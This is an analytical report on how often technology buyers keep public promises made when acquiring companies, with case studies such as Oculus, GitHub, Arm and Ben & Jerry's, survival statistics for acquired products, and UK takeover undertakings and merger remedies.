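### Oculus: a broken promise partly restored

Oculus, which made virtual reality headsets, had started with $2.4 million crowdfunded on Kickstarter, so many of its customers felt they had helped to build it. Many of them were angry when Facebook announced on 25 March 2014 that it was buying the company for $2 billion. Zuckerberg wrote that day that Oculus would "continue operating independently within Facebook" (reproduced in History of Information's *Facebook Acquires Oculus VR, Designer and Builder of Virtual Reality Headsets*). Griffith (2014) noted that this was the third time Facebook had paid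 at least $1 billion for a company with little or no revenue while planning to let it run independently.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, spent that night and the next morning answering questions on the discussion site Reddit. Newman collected his promises. The most specific was "You will not need a Facebook account to use or develop for the Rift", which was the company's first headset. Luckey also wrote that Oculus would not track people or "flash ads" at them. In another reply he used the word "guarantee", but he only guaranteed that people would not have to log into Facebook "every time" they used the headset. That wording allows Oculus to require a single login at the start, which the first promise rules out.

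The promise held for more than six years. In August 2020 Facebook announced in *A Single Way to Log Into Oculus and Unlock Social Features* that, from October, anyone using an Oculus device for the first time would need a Facebook account. People who already had a separate Oculus account could keep using it until 1 January 2023, after which their headsets would lose some functions. Every future model would require a Facebook account, even from existing customers.

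Facebook justified the requirement by saying that a single login would make it easier to find and play with friends, and that most users were already logging in with Facebook for chats, parties and events. It also thought that real identities would help it deal with bad behaviour. These are genuine advantages, but Facebook could have offered them to people who wanted them without requiring everyone else to join. The company also confirmed in the announcement that it would use information about people's activity in virtual reality to choose advertisements for them, which broke Luckey's promise not to track anyone as well. His promise about advertisements was still intact, but only in the narrow sense that Facebook did "not currently display ads in Oculus devices". Road to VR's *Here’s Where Facebook “Guaranteed” Users Would Never Need a Facebook Account* called that statement non-committal.

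Luckey had left Facebook in 2017. He believed the company had pushed him out over his politics, which Facebook denied. The Wall Street Journal reported that he received at least $100 million on leaving, mostly from shares and bonuses he would otherwise have received by 2019 (quoted by Voices of VR). When the new rules came out, he said that Facebook had approved his promises at the time and "on an ongoing basis", and that he had "really believed" in them (UploadVR, *Palmer Luckey 'Really Believed' Oculus Wouldn't Ever Require Facebook Sign-In*). Luckey had a grievance against Facebook, but his account is plausible, since the company let him answer customers for two days and does not seem to have corrected him. If his account is accurate, the promise was more than one employee's opinion.

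#### The reversal

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, opened a case against Facebook in late 2020 over the compulsory account. In October 2021 the company, by then renamed Meta, said it would drop the requirement. According to Android Central, it did so on 23 August 2022 by introducing a "Meta account" that has no social profile and that people can set up with an email address.

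Meta attributed the change to "a lot of feedback" from headset owners and to its new emphasis on virtual worlds over the Facebook site, while the Bundeskartellamt (2022) presented it as a response to its own concerns. The regulator had more leverage than the customers. In May 2022 it formally classed Meta as a company of "paramount significance", which gave the regulator wider powers, and Meta could not go ahead with selling the headsets in Germany until the two sides had settled the matter. But Meta announced the change before that classification, and it applied the new accounts in every country where it supported the headsets. If it had been responding only to German pressure, it could have changed the rules only in Germany. Both explanations are probably partly right.

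Meta also agreed, with certain exceptions, to keep the headset data of German users with a separate account apart from the data of its other services until the legal position was clear. Luckey had never explicitly promised this. The authority kept its case open and continued to examine how Meta combined data.

The Facebook account requirement lasted about 22 months. The customers Luckey was addressing, who already had Oculus accounts in 2014, could avoid joining Facebook if they never bought a newer model. They could use their old accounts until Meta accounts arrived, four months before the old ones were due to end. People who bought their first headset in 2021 had to join Facebook, as did existing customers who upgraded.

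The promise was true again at the ten-year cut-off in March 2024, so a coder who looked only at that date would enter *kept*. It is coded as *broken* because Facebook acted contrary to its words for almost two years, and some people had to give up either their money or their privacy. Facebook could easily undo a change to a login screen, but it could not have restored Oculus's independence as easily. The last founder left in 2019, and Road to VR argued that by then Facebook's own executives were running Oculus as just another team.

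### GitHub: seven years of autonomy, then less

GitHub is a website where programmers store their code and work on it together. By 2018 some 28 million people used it, including many who worked for Microsoft's competitors or disliked Microsoft for its past hostility to open-source software. On 4 June 2018 Microsoft announced it would buy GitHub for $7.5 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that GitHub would "retain its developer-first ethos, operate independently and remain an open platform" (Microsoft). He added that programmers could keep using any language or operating system and running their code "on any cloud and any device", and he repeated this to investors.

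That sentence contains two promises, the first about who runs GitHub and the second about what its users can do, along with an ethos that nobody can measure. One promise has been kept better than the other.

In the same post, Nadella said that GitHub's new chief executive, Nat Friedman, would report to Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud business. Friedman was already a Microsoft vice president. GitHub's co-founder Chris Wanstrath gave up the top job and became a technical adviser. It was clear from the first day that Microsoft would be involved in GitHub's management, so "independently" can only have meant that GitHub would keep a chief executive, staff and plans of its own. It kept them for seven years. Friedman left in 2021, and his successor as chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, reportedly began to answer to the head of Microsoft's developer division (TechYes), a step further down the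 chain of command.

On 11 August 2025 Dohmke announced that he was leaving to found another company. He wrote that GitHub and its leaders would continue "as part of Microsoft's CoreAI organization" (GitHub), an engineering group that Microsoft had set up in January to build AI tools. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025), citing Axios, reported that Microsoft did not plan to replace him and would divide his duties among CoreAI's managers. Runtime's *Why Microsoft's decision to bury GitHub in its CoreAI group* described GitHub's independence as having "formally ended" that day.

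Competition seems to explain the timing. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, had been an early success, but by 2025 rivals such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code were attracting its customers. In January 2026 Microsoft began to overhaul GitHub in response, moving teams around to build better coding agents, according to Business Insider's sources (ITPro's *Microsoft is shaking up GitHub in preparation for a battle*). GitHub had become important to Microsoft's plans, and Microsoft may have thought a separate chief executive would cause delays.

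The two companies have grown closer since. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft 2.5* that GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, now also leads marketing to developers across Microsoft. GitHub is also moving from its own data centres to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Daigle told Foley that the move was about 60 percent done. By October 2026, GitHub had copied nearly all of its repositories, the folders that hold each project's code, to Azure, which was handling about half of the traffic (ServerNews, *GitHub перевела 99,99999 % репозиториев в облако Azure*). GitHub attributes the timing and form of the move to fast-growing traffic from AI agents and limited electricity at its own sites. The need for capacity appears real, because in June Microsoft reportedly turned to Amazon, its main competitor in cloud computing, for help keeping GitHub running (Okemwa, 2026, *AI‑driven GitHub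 outages pushed Microsoft into an unexpected alliance with Amazon*).

The move does not break Nadella's promise of an open platform. He promised that users could run their own code on any cloud, and that does not depend on where GitHub keeps its copies. In *‘We see more developers building and pushing way more projects’*, an interview with Bhatia, Daigle still describes GitHub as a home for developers "no matter what they are building or which tools they use" and puts the number of users at 225 million. Programmers would have good reason to leave if they thought Microsoft had closed the platform to competing tools, but there is little sign so far that they are leaving.

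The promise of independence is coded as *broken* in August 2025, after seven years and two months. A strict coder might choose 2021, or say that GitHub was never independent. GitHub still has its own name, website and chief operating officer, so a lenient coder might say it operates independently in the sense Nadella meant, but this is hard to accept because Microsoft abolished the one post that had distinguished GitHub from any other department.

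### What the broken promises have in common

In most of the broken cases, keeping the promise had come to mean giving up large commercial gains. DoubleClick's records were worth more to Google once it could link them to people who used several devices. Instagram had no revenue when Facebook bought it but grew into a large part of Facebook's advertising business. GitHub became Microsoft's main route to programmers who were choosing AI tools. In the kept cases, the buyer gave up less. Amazon could sell shoes through Zappos without changing how Zappos treated its staff. Red Hat's neutrality is part of what IBM paid for, because customers who run Red Hat's software on other companies' clouds might leave if IBM started to favour its own.

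This explanation is too easy to fit to past cases, because almost any breach looks profitable afterwards. Twitch fits less well, since Amazon reportedly kept losing money there and might have been expected to step in. In a fair test, people who didn't know the outcome would estimate how much each promise would cost the buyer to keep, using only what was known on the day of the sale. Oculus would be hard for them to judge, because Facebook wanted social features and data from the headsets by 2020 but had hardly any headsets to collect data from in 2014.

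Founders' departures are a less reliable sign. They came before the breach at Oculus, at about the same time at Instagram, and partly after it at WhatsApp. At GitHub, the co-founder gave up the top job when the sale closed in 2018, almost seven years before the breach. Red Hat and LinkedIn each changed chief executives at least twice without losing their separate management. Founders also leave because they are losing control, so a resignation can result from the breach as easily as cause it. A resignation may still be a useful warning, particularly if the buyer fills the post with one of its own executives or leaves it empty.

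Changing the buying company's chief executive had little consistent effect on whether these pledges were kept. Zuckerberg and Nadella were still in charge when their companies broke promises the two men had made. IBM left Red Hat's separate management in place when it replaced its chief executive in 2020. Yahoo was the only buyer whose promise failed along with the executive who had made it.

### How much the tally depends on the coder

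Eight promises is a small sample. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for three out of eight runs from about 9 to 76 percent, and even that wrongly treats the cases as unrelated. Facebook made three of the promises and broke all three, while Amazon made two and kept both. In these cases, the buyer's identity would have predicted the outcome better than the base rate.

The total also depends on which promises are counted. If the WhatsApp row used the promise about advertising, which lasted eleven years, four of the eight promises would have survived ten years. If the Oculus row used the promise of independence, a strict coder could count it as broken by the fifth year. Removing DoubleClick, whose wording dates from after the sale, leaves three of seven.

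Adding cases has less effect. Google folded Nest into its hardware division in 2018 and merged Waze's staff with the Google Maps team in 2022, both within ten years of buying them. YouTube still has its own chief executive. Coding the first two as broken and YouTube as kept would make the total four out of eleven, or 36 percent.

The share of pledges that last ten years depends most on how generous the coder is, and a generous coder and a strict one could both defend every entry. A generous coder who accepts a separate app and brand as independence would count Instagram and WhatsApp as kept. The same coder might accept Google's default setting as consent, and say that Yahoo kept its word on Tumblr until Yahoo itself was sold. Only Oculus would then count as broken, and the survival rate would be seven out of eight, or 88 percent. A strict coder could count LinkedIn as broken because its chief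 executive took on part of Microsoft's Office business in 2025, leaving two out of eight, or 25 percent.

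## What larger samples show happens to companies after they are bought

Ten deals are too few for a firm rate, but economists have followed hundreds of acquired companies using simpler tests, such as whether the product is still available. Although they did not record whether anyone had made a promise, their figures show how often the things buyers promise to preserve actually last, which gives a starting point for judging a pledge.

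### Products

Most of this research covers purchases by five American companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. *Mergers in the digital economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) lists 175 companies that the five bought from 2015 to 2017 and reports the status of their products in September 2019. It counts a product as discontinued if its owner no longer supplied, maintained or upgraded it under its original name. The five had discontinued 105 products (60 percent), most within a year of the purchase. Another 47 were still running, and the status of the remaining 23 was unclear. Apple had discontinued 79 percent of the products it bought and Microsoft 50 percent.

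Right-censoring again means that even 60 percent was probably too low as a long-run figure, because some of the purchases were less than two years old. Other things being equal, a product bought in 2017 was about 28 percentage points less likely to have been discontinued than one bought in 2015.

Gautier and Maitry (2024), in *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation*, extended the list to 329 purchases made up to 2021 and sorted the acquired products more finely. A "continued" product keeps its original name and its own website. An "integrated" product is available only through the buyer's site, sometimes under a new name. The rest have disappeared, with or without an announcement. They checked the products in January 2024. A year later, Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, repeated the exercise after removing two entries that were not completed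 acquisitions.

The table leaves out purchases with unclear outcomes, which raises the rates. "No longer separate" covers products that have disappeared and products the buyer has integrated.

| Study | Purchases with a known outcome | Checked | No longer on offer | No longer separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and Lamesch | 152, from 2015–2017 | September 2019 | – | 69% |
| Gautier and Maitry | 300, from 2015–2021 | January 2024 | 63% | 70% |
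| Bottan and Gautier | 298, from 2015–2021 | January 2025 | 67% | 80% |

In the year of the rise from 70 to 80 percent, 31 percent of the 89 products counted as continued in January 2024 lost that status by January 2025. That rate is far too high to fit the earlier history of the same purchases. More than half of the change came from Microsoft, where the number of continued products dropped from 41 to 25 while the number of integrated ones rose from 3 to 16. Microsoft may have moved many websites that year, or the second team may have classified products differently. Gautier and Maitry call the boundary between continued and integrated products "a bit blurry".

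It is easier to judge whether a product still exists, and by that measure the change was much smaller. The number of products on offer fell from 108 to 99, or about 8 percent. By January 2024, an average of about six years after purchase, 37 percent of the products had survived, which corresponds to a loss of roughly 15 percent a year. The slower recent decline fits the finding that most closures come early, so a product that has survived several years under a new owner has better prospects than the overall figures suggest.

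Bottan and Gautier examined 36 products whose owners had publicly announced that they were ending them, looking for signs that the buyer had wanted to eliminate a competitor. In nine cases, the announcement came in the year of the purchase or the year after, and the buyer had a similar product of its own. Many other purchases were probably for the technology or the engineers. The motive matters to competition authorities, but ending a product breaks a promise to keep it going whatever the motive.

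The main weakness of all three studies is the lack of a control group of similar start-ups that nobody bought. Many young companies fail, so some of these products would have disappeared anyway, perhaps sooner. Gautier and Maitry do, however, cite work by Eisfeld (2023) that allows a comparison between kinds of buyer. Buyers of software start-ups discontinued 57 percent of the acquired products under their original names, but the share was 80 percent when the buyer was one of the five giants. This suggests that the giants' record should not be generalized to all buyers, though it doesn't prove that they are worse owners, because smaller buyers may choose different start-ups.

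The rate also looks higher for AI companies. *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) found that the five had discontinued the products of 46 of the 56 AI companies they bought from 2015 to 2021, or 82 percent. It left out later purchases because it was too early to judge them. The paper's figure for all industries is 61 percent, but 67 percent is a fairer comparison because it excludes 29 unclear cases, and the AI group has none.

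Even this smaller gap may have little to do with AI. Gautier and Maitry used a broader AI category that included data analytics and covered almost 30 percent of the acquisitions they studied. Companies in that category were younger than average, and young companies have their products discontinued more often. Once Gautier and Maitry allowed for the company's age, the buyer and a few other factors, AI companies were no more likely than others to have their products discontinued.

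### Apps, prices and data

Few studies examine whether a product that survives an acquisition keeps its policies. The closest is *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* (Affeldt and Kesler, 2021), which covers mobile apps. Affeldt and Kesler identified 203 purchases by the same five companies between October 2015 and October 2019. They matched 54 apps from these deals to a database of Google Play listings they had copied every three months.

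Half of the apps were eventually withdrawn, and these tended to be smaller and to request less private data than the apps that survived. The surviving apps became free but requested more permissions that expose private information, such as a phone's location, contacts or browsing history. WhatsApp made a similar change in 2016, when it dropped its fee and began sharing data with Facebook.

The new owners may not have caused the increase. Similar apps that competed with the acquired ones also became more likely to ask for sensitive permissions, which Affeldt and Kesler say may reflect a general trend. They formally tested the effect of a purchase only on the competitors, whose developers issued fewer updates but did not change their prices or permissions in response. Only 33 of the acquired apps had data from both before and after the sale.

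Permissions are also an imperfect guide to privacy promises, because they show what an app can read on a phone, not what its owner does with the information. WhatsApp already had its users' phone numbers when it started passing them to Facebook, so it needed no new permission, and a study of this kind could have missed the best-known broken promise in the field. The study also can't test promises about advertising, because its records of which apps carried ads were too incomplete to analyse.

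### Staff and contracts

Some companies buy a start-up mainly to recruit its employees, which is known as acqui-hiring. Gautier and Maitry report that Ng and Stuart (2022) found higher turnover among employees who joined through an acquisition than among regular hires at the same kind of company. Gautier and Lamesch cite J. Daniel Kim (2018) and Ng and Stuart for the conclusion that buying a company is not necessarily an effective way to recruit.

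Ordinary hires are a sensible comparison group, since people leave every employer. But unlike acquired staff, they applied to work for the company. Some acquired staff would have left after any change of owner, however well the buyer treated them, so high turnover is poor evidence that a buyer broke its word. It does make a pledge easier to break, since the people who leave are often the ones who remember why the company made it and would object to a change.

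Sellers could go beyond a public statement and write protection for staff or users into the sale contract. The studies of products and apps do not cover contract terms, and Affeldt and Kesler found that even the price of most purchases was not public. Somebody must also be able to enforce such a clause. After the sale, the buyer controls the company, and the former shareholders have been paid and may have little reason to sue. Users and employees usually have no rights under a contract they did not sign, unless it grants them some. The clause that WhatsApp's founders negotiated protected only the founders.

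### From acquired products to pledges

About one in three of the products in the latest study were still on offer in January 2025, three to ten years after the purchases. When a large technology company buys a start-up and promises that its product will continue, and nothing else is known about the deal, a reasonable starting estimate is therefore about a one-in-three chance that the product will last that long.

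A promise that the company will run itself is less likely to be kept, because only one product in five still had its own name and website, and having them does not make a company independent. Gautier and Lamesch cite Instagram and WhatsApp as products that continued after a takeover, although Facebook broke its independence pledge for both. The closure figures are of little use for judging promises about advertising or data, since closing a product does not break them.

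These odds need adjusting for the kind of company. Half of the targets in Gautier and Maitry's list were no more than five years old, and half of those with known funding had raised less than $10 million. Companies that attract public pledges are often much bigger. Older companies, and those that had raised more rounds of funding, were more likely to keep their products. The ten deals in the previous section were each worth at least $500 million. Only two of them, LinkedIn and GitHub, fall within the years and buyers this research covers, and both are still running under their own names.

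The pledge itself is also information, because buyers do not hand out pledges at random. How much it should change the odds depends on how often buyers make pledges in deals where the product later survives, compared with deals where it does not:

odds given a pledge = starting odds × (share of surviving products with a pledge ÷ share of discontinued products with a pledge)

Nobody has measured these two shares, but invented figures can show how much they matter. If buyers made pledges for 30 percent of the products that survived and 5 percent of those that did not, the ratio would be six. The odds of survival would then rise from one to two (a 33 percent chance) to three to one (75 percent). If the shares were 10 and 20 percent instead, the ratio would be a half, and the chance of survival would fall from 33 to 20 percent.

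The ratio is likely to be above one for promises that a product will continue. Buyers who are paying for a popular product and its users have good reason to reassure those users, and would probably have kept the product going without a pledge. Those who only want a start-up's engineers have little reason to promise its users anything. Gautier and Lamesch cite research by Puranam and Srikanth (2007) that supports this distinction. It found that buyers are more likely to leave a company independent if they want its product, and to absorb it if they want its technology.

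Selection can also work the other way. People ask for a promise when they are worried, possibly because the buyer would gain from breaking it. WhatsApp's users had good reason to ask what an advertising company wanted with their data, while Zappos's customers didn't need Amazon to promise that it would keep selling shoes. Promises may also be most common when the two companies compete, since users then fear that the buyer will close the product. Gautier and Maitry found that announced closures were more likely when the acquired product belonged to the buyer's main line of business. That result comes from only 40 closures, and they found no clear effect when they also counted products that had disappeared without an announcement.

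The first kind of selection probably dominates for promises about a product's survival, so the odds that a buyer will keep a pledge to continue a well-known product should be better than one to two. The second kind could easily be stronger for promises about data, advertising or control, because these promises restrict what makes a purchase profitable. The closure statistics are no reason to be more confident that buyers will keep them.

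None of this shows that a pledge makes a buyer behave better. A pledge can predict survival because buyers make pledges about products they already mean to keep. A forecaster needs only the correlation, but a founder deciding whether to hold out for a pledge needs to know whether it would change what the buyer does. A researcher could start by checking which of the 327 purchase announcements included a pledge, then comparing survival between products with and without one, matched by age, size and buyer.

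## Binding takeover promises and whether they were honoured

Some buyers make their promises to an outside body that records them, asks for proof of compliance and can act on a breach. If enforcement makes a difference, these promises should last longer than the unenforceable ones about independence. Britain's rules on such promises are unusually explicit and grew out of the dispute over Cadbury's Somerdale factory.

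### Kraft's statement about Somerdale

Cadbury announced in 2007 that it would close its Somerdale factory and move production to Poland. When Kraft announced its interest in Cadbury in September 2009, it said it believed it would be "in a position to continue to operate the Somerdale facility", according to TheBusinessDesk's *Kraft rapped for Cadbury takeover*. Kraft won shareholders' approval in February 2010. A week later, Just Food reports, it said that "extensive talks" with senior management had convinced it that the site must close.

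The Takeover Panel, which writes and enforces the Takeover Code, publicly criticised Kraft that May, its first such censure in almost three years (ConfectioneryNews' *Takeover Panel censures Kraft over Cadbury bid* (2010)). The Panel accepted that Kraft had honestly believed it could save the factory, but found that it had no reasonable basis for the belief. Kraft did not know the details of Cadbury's phased closure of the factory. When Cadbury's representatives said the closure was well advanced, Kraft neither asked for more information nor corrected its earlier statement (the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2010)).

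The Panel therefore punished Kraft for making a careless statement, and would have had the same complaint even if Kraft had later kept the factory open. The European Commission's fine over WhatsApp was likewise for a false statement. Members of Parliament called Kraft's conduct irresponsible and asked ministers to monitor its other commitments. The UK Government agreed to do so but admitted that it had "limited powers" to make Kraft comply.

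### Two kinds of statement

The Takeover Panel began reviewing its rules within weeks of the takeover, according to its *RS 2011/1* (2011), and from 2011 it required bidders to say more about their plans. A second dispute followed in 2014, when the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy its British rival AstraZeneca and made promises about research jobs that critics thought it could escape. New rules that took effect on 12 January 2015 separate two kinds of statement, according to Osborne Clarke's *After the affair*.

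Every bidder must make an *intention statement* describing its plans for the target's business, research, staff, sites, headquarters and pension schemes, or stating that it plans no changes. The statement must be accurate when made and rest on reasonable grounds, the two tests the Panel applied to Kraft. It normally covers 12 months. Sinclair, writing for the accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that the Panel asks for a follow-up at the end of that period but cannot impose a fine or enforce the statement in court. The Panel can censure a bidder. An investment banker told Sinclair that bidders also fear "cold shouldering", in which City firms refuse to work for an offender.

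A *post-offer undertaking* is voluntary, but a bidder that gives one must comply with it and send the Panel written reports. The Panel can also require the bidder to appoint an independent supervisor and, as a last resort, ask a court to order compliance (Conventus Law, 2016).

Bidders have responded to the compulsory rule by saying as little as possible. The Takeover Panel's *Panel Bulletin 7* (May 2024) lists four excuses that the Panel's executive would not accept. Some bidders said they had no intentions because they were still unsure what savings the deal would bring. Others said that a job cut was too small to describe, that their only plan for the first year was a strategic review, or that their wording was standard or close to what another bidder had used about another company. The executive replied that a bidder will almost always have specific plans and must state them.

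Giles Distin, a takeover lawyer, told Sinclair that bidders use such wording to keep their options open after the deal without causing political trouble before it. Clearer statements might also worry the target and its managers. A bidder that announces only a review can hardly break its word, so the rate at which bidders honour their intention statements would probably be high and mean very little. Most of these statements would not count as pledges under the rules used here, because nobody could check them.

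### SoftBank and Arm

SoftBank gave the first post-offer undertakings under the new rules when it bid for Arm in July 2016. The promises were politically useful. Theresa May, who had just become prime minister, planned to examine how takeovers affected the national interest, and her business secretary, Greg Clark, wanted SoftBank's job commitments made binding, Fortune reported.

SoftBank promised to double Arm's UK workforce from 1,749 to 3,498 by September 2021. It also promised to keep the share of technical staff at 76.7 percent, so it could not meet the target by hiring cheap support workers (City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May*). SoftBank reported its progress every year and appointed the accountants Grant Thornton to audit the figures. The rules allowed some flexibility, since part of the early growth came from people SoftBank had transferred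 to Arm from its own payroll (ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out*).

The 2018 and 2019 figures below are calculated from the yearly increases in Khalili's *Arm scrambling to meet pledge to double UK headcount*. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from Silicon UK, which took them from the Financial Times.

| Autumn | UK staff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,749 | – |
| 2018 | 2,534 | +785 in two years |
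| 2019 | 2,742 | +208 |
| 2020 | 3,004 | +262 |
| 2021 | more than 3,500 | about +500 |
| 2022 | 2,800 | about −700 |

A year before the deadline, Arm was 494 people short and needed to hire almost twice as fast as it had in the previous 12 months. SoftBank had by then agreed to sell the company to the American chip maker Nvidia, and the pandemic had slowed recruitment. Arm's chief executive, Simon Segars, said the pledge still stood, and Arm met it. This late hiring is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a binding promise changed what a company did, although Arm may have been catching up after the pandemic.

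The sale to Nvidia collapsed in February 2022. Segars resigned, and his successor, Rene Haas, announced job cuts the next month. Reports that autumn used the same figures but gave very different impressions of the size of the cuts. The headline of City A.M.'s *Chip designer Arm’s workforce nearly halves despite SoftBank promise* is wrong. Arm lost about 700 jobs, which was 40 percent of the 1,750 it had added since the takeover, the figure used in these stories, but 20 percent of all its UK staff. Tom's Hardware's *Arm’s UK Staff Cut ‘By up to 20%'* gives both percentages but describes the cuts as going against SoftBank's promise, which had expired a year earlier.

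Britain did lose more than its share. Arm's workforce in other countries fell by 550, or about 16 percent. Former employees told the Financial Times that uncertainty about the company's future had driven staff away, so some of the people who left were not dismissed. Arm sources told Corfield that the reductions had mainly affected administrative staff, which would have spared the technical jobs that Britain most wanted to protect. Even after the cuts, Arm employed 60 percent more people in the UK than it had in 2016. Its worldwide workforce has since passed the 2021 peak of 6,950, reaching an average of 9,024 in the year to March 2026 (Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026)).

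### GKN and Sky

Herbert Smith Freehills, the law firm that advised the Panel on the Arm case, predicted that undertakings would not become common. Distin still called them "very rare" in his interview with Sinclair and said bidders tend to give them when the target is especially important to the economy or to an industry. Two other well-known sets of undertakings date from 2018.

Melrose, a British company that buys, improves and resells manufacturers, made a hostile bid for the engineering group GKN. It promised to stay listed and based in Britain for five years, and to spend at least 2.2 percent of GKN's sales on research. It also agreed with ministers not to sell GKN's aerospace business before April 2023 without their consent. Melrose appears to have complied. On 20 April 2023, five years and a day after completing the takeover, it split off GKN's car-parts business as a separate company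 called Dowlais. The promises did not rule out the split, but the date suggests that Melrose's managers timed it around the end of the five-year term. The promises also did not cover jobs at particular sites, and in 2021 GKN announced the closure of a car-parts factory in Birmingham with more than 500 workers.

The American cable company Comcast promised to keep the broadcaster Sky's headquarters in west London for five years and to maintain the funding of its news channel for ten. Sky is still based there, three years after the first promise expired. The second promise runs until 2028. In 2025 Sky proposed to cut some 2,000 jobs and close three call centres, which did not break any undertaking. The news promise is more interesting because a news channel can lose money for years, which gives an owner that wants to save money a reason to break it.

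Buyers have given at least three sets of undertakings since 2015, with no known breach. All three buyers promised things they could measure and control, but left out much of what employees care about most, such as whether a given workplace will stay open.

### Promises to competition authorities

A competition authority can require companies to make promises before it approves their merger. Some of these *merger commitments* require a one-time sale of part of a business. Others, called conduct remedies, require a company to behave in a certain way for years. Conduct remedies are closer to the pledges in this report.

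In 2009 Oracle agreed to buy Sun Microsystems, which owned the free database MySQL. The European Commission feared that Oracle would neglect MySQL to protect its own expensive database. That December Oracle published ten pledges that would last for five years after the deal closed. The most important was to keep improving MySQL and releasing new versions under an open-source licence. The Commission took the pledges into account but approved the deal without formal conditions, so the pledges were less binding than people often assume. Oracle did keep improving and releasing the free edition. From 2011 it also sold extra features only to paying customers, which annoyed MySQL's original developers but did not contradict the pledge. The free edition still exists more than a decade after the pledges expired, although critics complain that Oracle puts much of its effort into a paid cloud version.

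When Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, the European Commission imposed formal conditions for five years. Microsoft had to let computer makers in Europe sell Windows machines without LinkedIn installed, and let rival professional networks keep their existing links to its Office programs. An independent trustee monitored Microsoft. The conditions ended in December 2021 with no announced breach. They did not cover Microsoft's separate promise to let LinkedIn run itself, which Microsoft has also kept so far.

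Google's purchase of Fitbit, which makes wristbands that record exercise and sleep, was closer to the WhatsApp case. To win approval in December 2020, Google promised the Commission that it would not use European users' Fitbit health data for advertising for ten years, and that it would store this data separately from its advertising data. The Commission can extend the advertising promise by up to ten more years. Google has since made new Fitbit customers use a Google account, much as Facebook did with Oculus, but no regulator appears to have found that it broke the advertising promise. Australia's competition authority rejected a similar offer from Google, partly because it doubted that anyone could monitor compliance properly.

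Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached the same view of Nvidia's bid for Arm in 2021. It found that the promises Nvidia offered carried considerable risks of "specification, circumvention, and monitoring and enforcement", meaning that they would be hard to write precisely, easy for Nvidia to get around, and hard for outsiders to police. The CMA concluded that no promise about conduct could settle its concerns at that stage, because Arm's contracts and markets were so complex and changeable.

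#### How well such remedies work

In *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012*, published in 2017, the Federal Trade Commission examined 50 of its merger orders in detail by interviewing the companies, their competitors and their customers. It counted an order as a success if competition stayed at or returned to its earlier level. More than 80 percent succeeded, including all those that required the sale of a whole operating business and about 70 percent of those that required the sale of selected assets. Only four orders concerned mergers between a supplier and its customer, where conduct remedies are most common. The agency judged all four successful, but four cases are too few to support a general rate, and the agency was evaluating its own orders.

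The economist John Kwoka is much more sceptical. In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), he collected studies of price changes after American mergers. On average, prices had risen more after mergers that authorities approved with conduct remedies than after those where they required a sale of assets. He and Diana Moss had argued earlier that a conduct remedy requires a company to act against its own interest every day, while the authority sees only part of what the company does. Michael Vita and David Osinski, two economists at the FTC, replied that Kwoka's sample was small and came from a few industries, which weakens his figures but not the argument about incentives.

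The FTC and Kwoka measured effects on competition and prices, which show only indirectly whether companies kept their promises. A company can obey a condition while competition still suffers, or break one with little effect on prices. Live Nation, a concert promoter, clearly broke a condition of its 2010 merger with the ticket seller Ticketmaster. It had agreed not to punish venues for choosing another ticket seller. In 2019 the US Department of Justice said Live Nation had repeatedly done so, and the company accepted a five-and-a-half-year extension of the conditions. That enforcement came almost a decade after the merger, but the FTC's 2014 letter never led to any enforcement for WhatsApp users.

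### Ben & Jerry's: a contract without an end date

Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, were known for their political campaigns, and the sale contract created an independent board to protect the company's social mission and brand integrity. The board chose most of its own members and could sue Unilever, which kept control of finance and operations. The arrangement had no end date.

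Unilever's 2000 agreement with Ben & Jerry's worked without a major public conflict for about two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's board sued, arguing that the decision concerned the social mission, while Unilever considered it operational. A judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled in December 2022. In late 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked its statements in support of Palestinian refugees. It later alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive over the company's activism. Unilever rejected the claims. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying that the independence promised in 2000 was gone.

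Unilever turned its ice-cream division, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on membership of Ben & Jerry's independent board, which ruled out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and other long-serving directors. Magnum presented this as good governance, and many companies have similar limits. But the board's power depended on choosing its own members, and the owner had now decided who could no longer serve. At the start of 2026 the board was still independent on paper, but its owner had rewritten its rules.

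The promise is best coded as *broken* in December 2025, because the rule change is on record and does not depend on either side's account of private arguments. A strict coder would choose 2022, while a lenient one might wait for a court to decide whether the contract allowed the new limit. On the main coding, the promise lasted more than 25 years, longer than any of the unenforceable ones examined earlier. The board could defend it in court, an option that WhatsApp users and Oculus headset owners did not have. But the contract left unclear where "social mission" ended and "operations" began, so each side could claim that a dispute fell within its own area.

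### Whether being binding makes the difference

The table takes one promise from each deal.

| Deal | Promise | Term | Code in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, Arm | Double UK staff | 5 years | expired |
| Melrose, GKN | Stay listed and based in Britain | 5 years | expired |
| Comcast, Sky | Fund Sky News | 10 years | kept |
| Oracle, MySQL | Free new versions | 5 years | expired |
| Microsoft, LinkedIn | Access for rival networks | 5 years | expired |
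| Google, Fitbit | No health data for advertising | 10 years | kept |
| Unilever, Ben & Jerry's | Independent board | none | broken, December 2025 |

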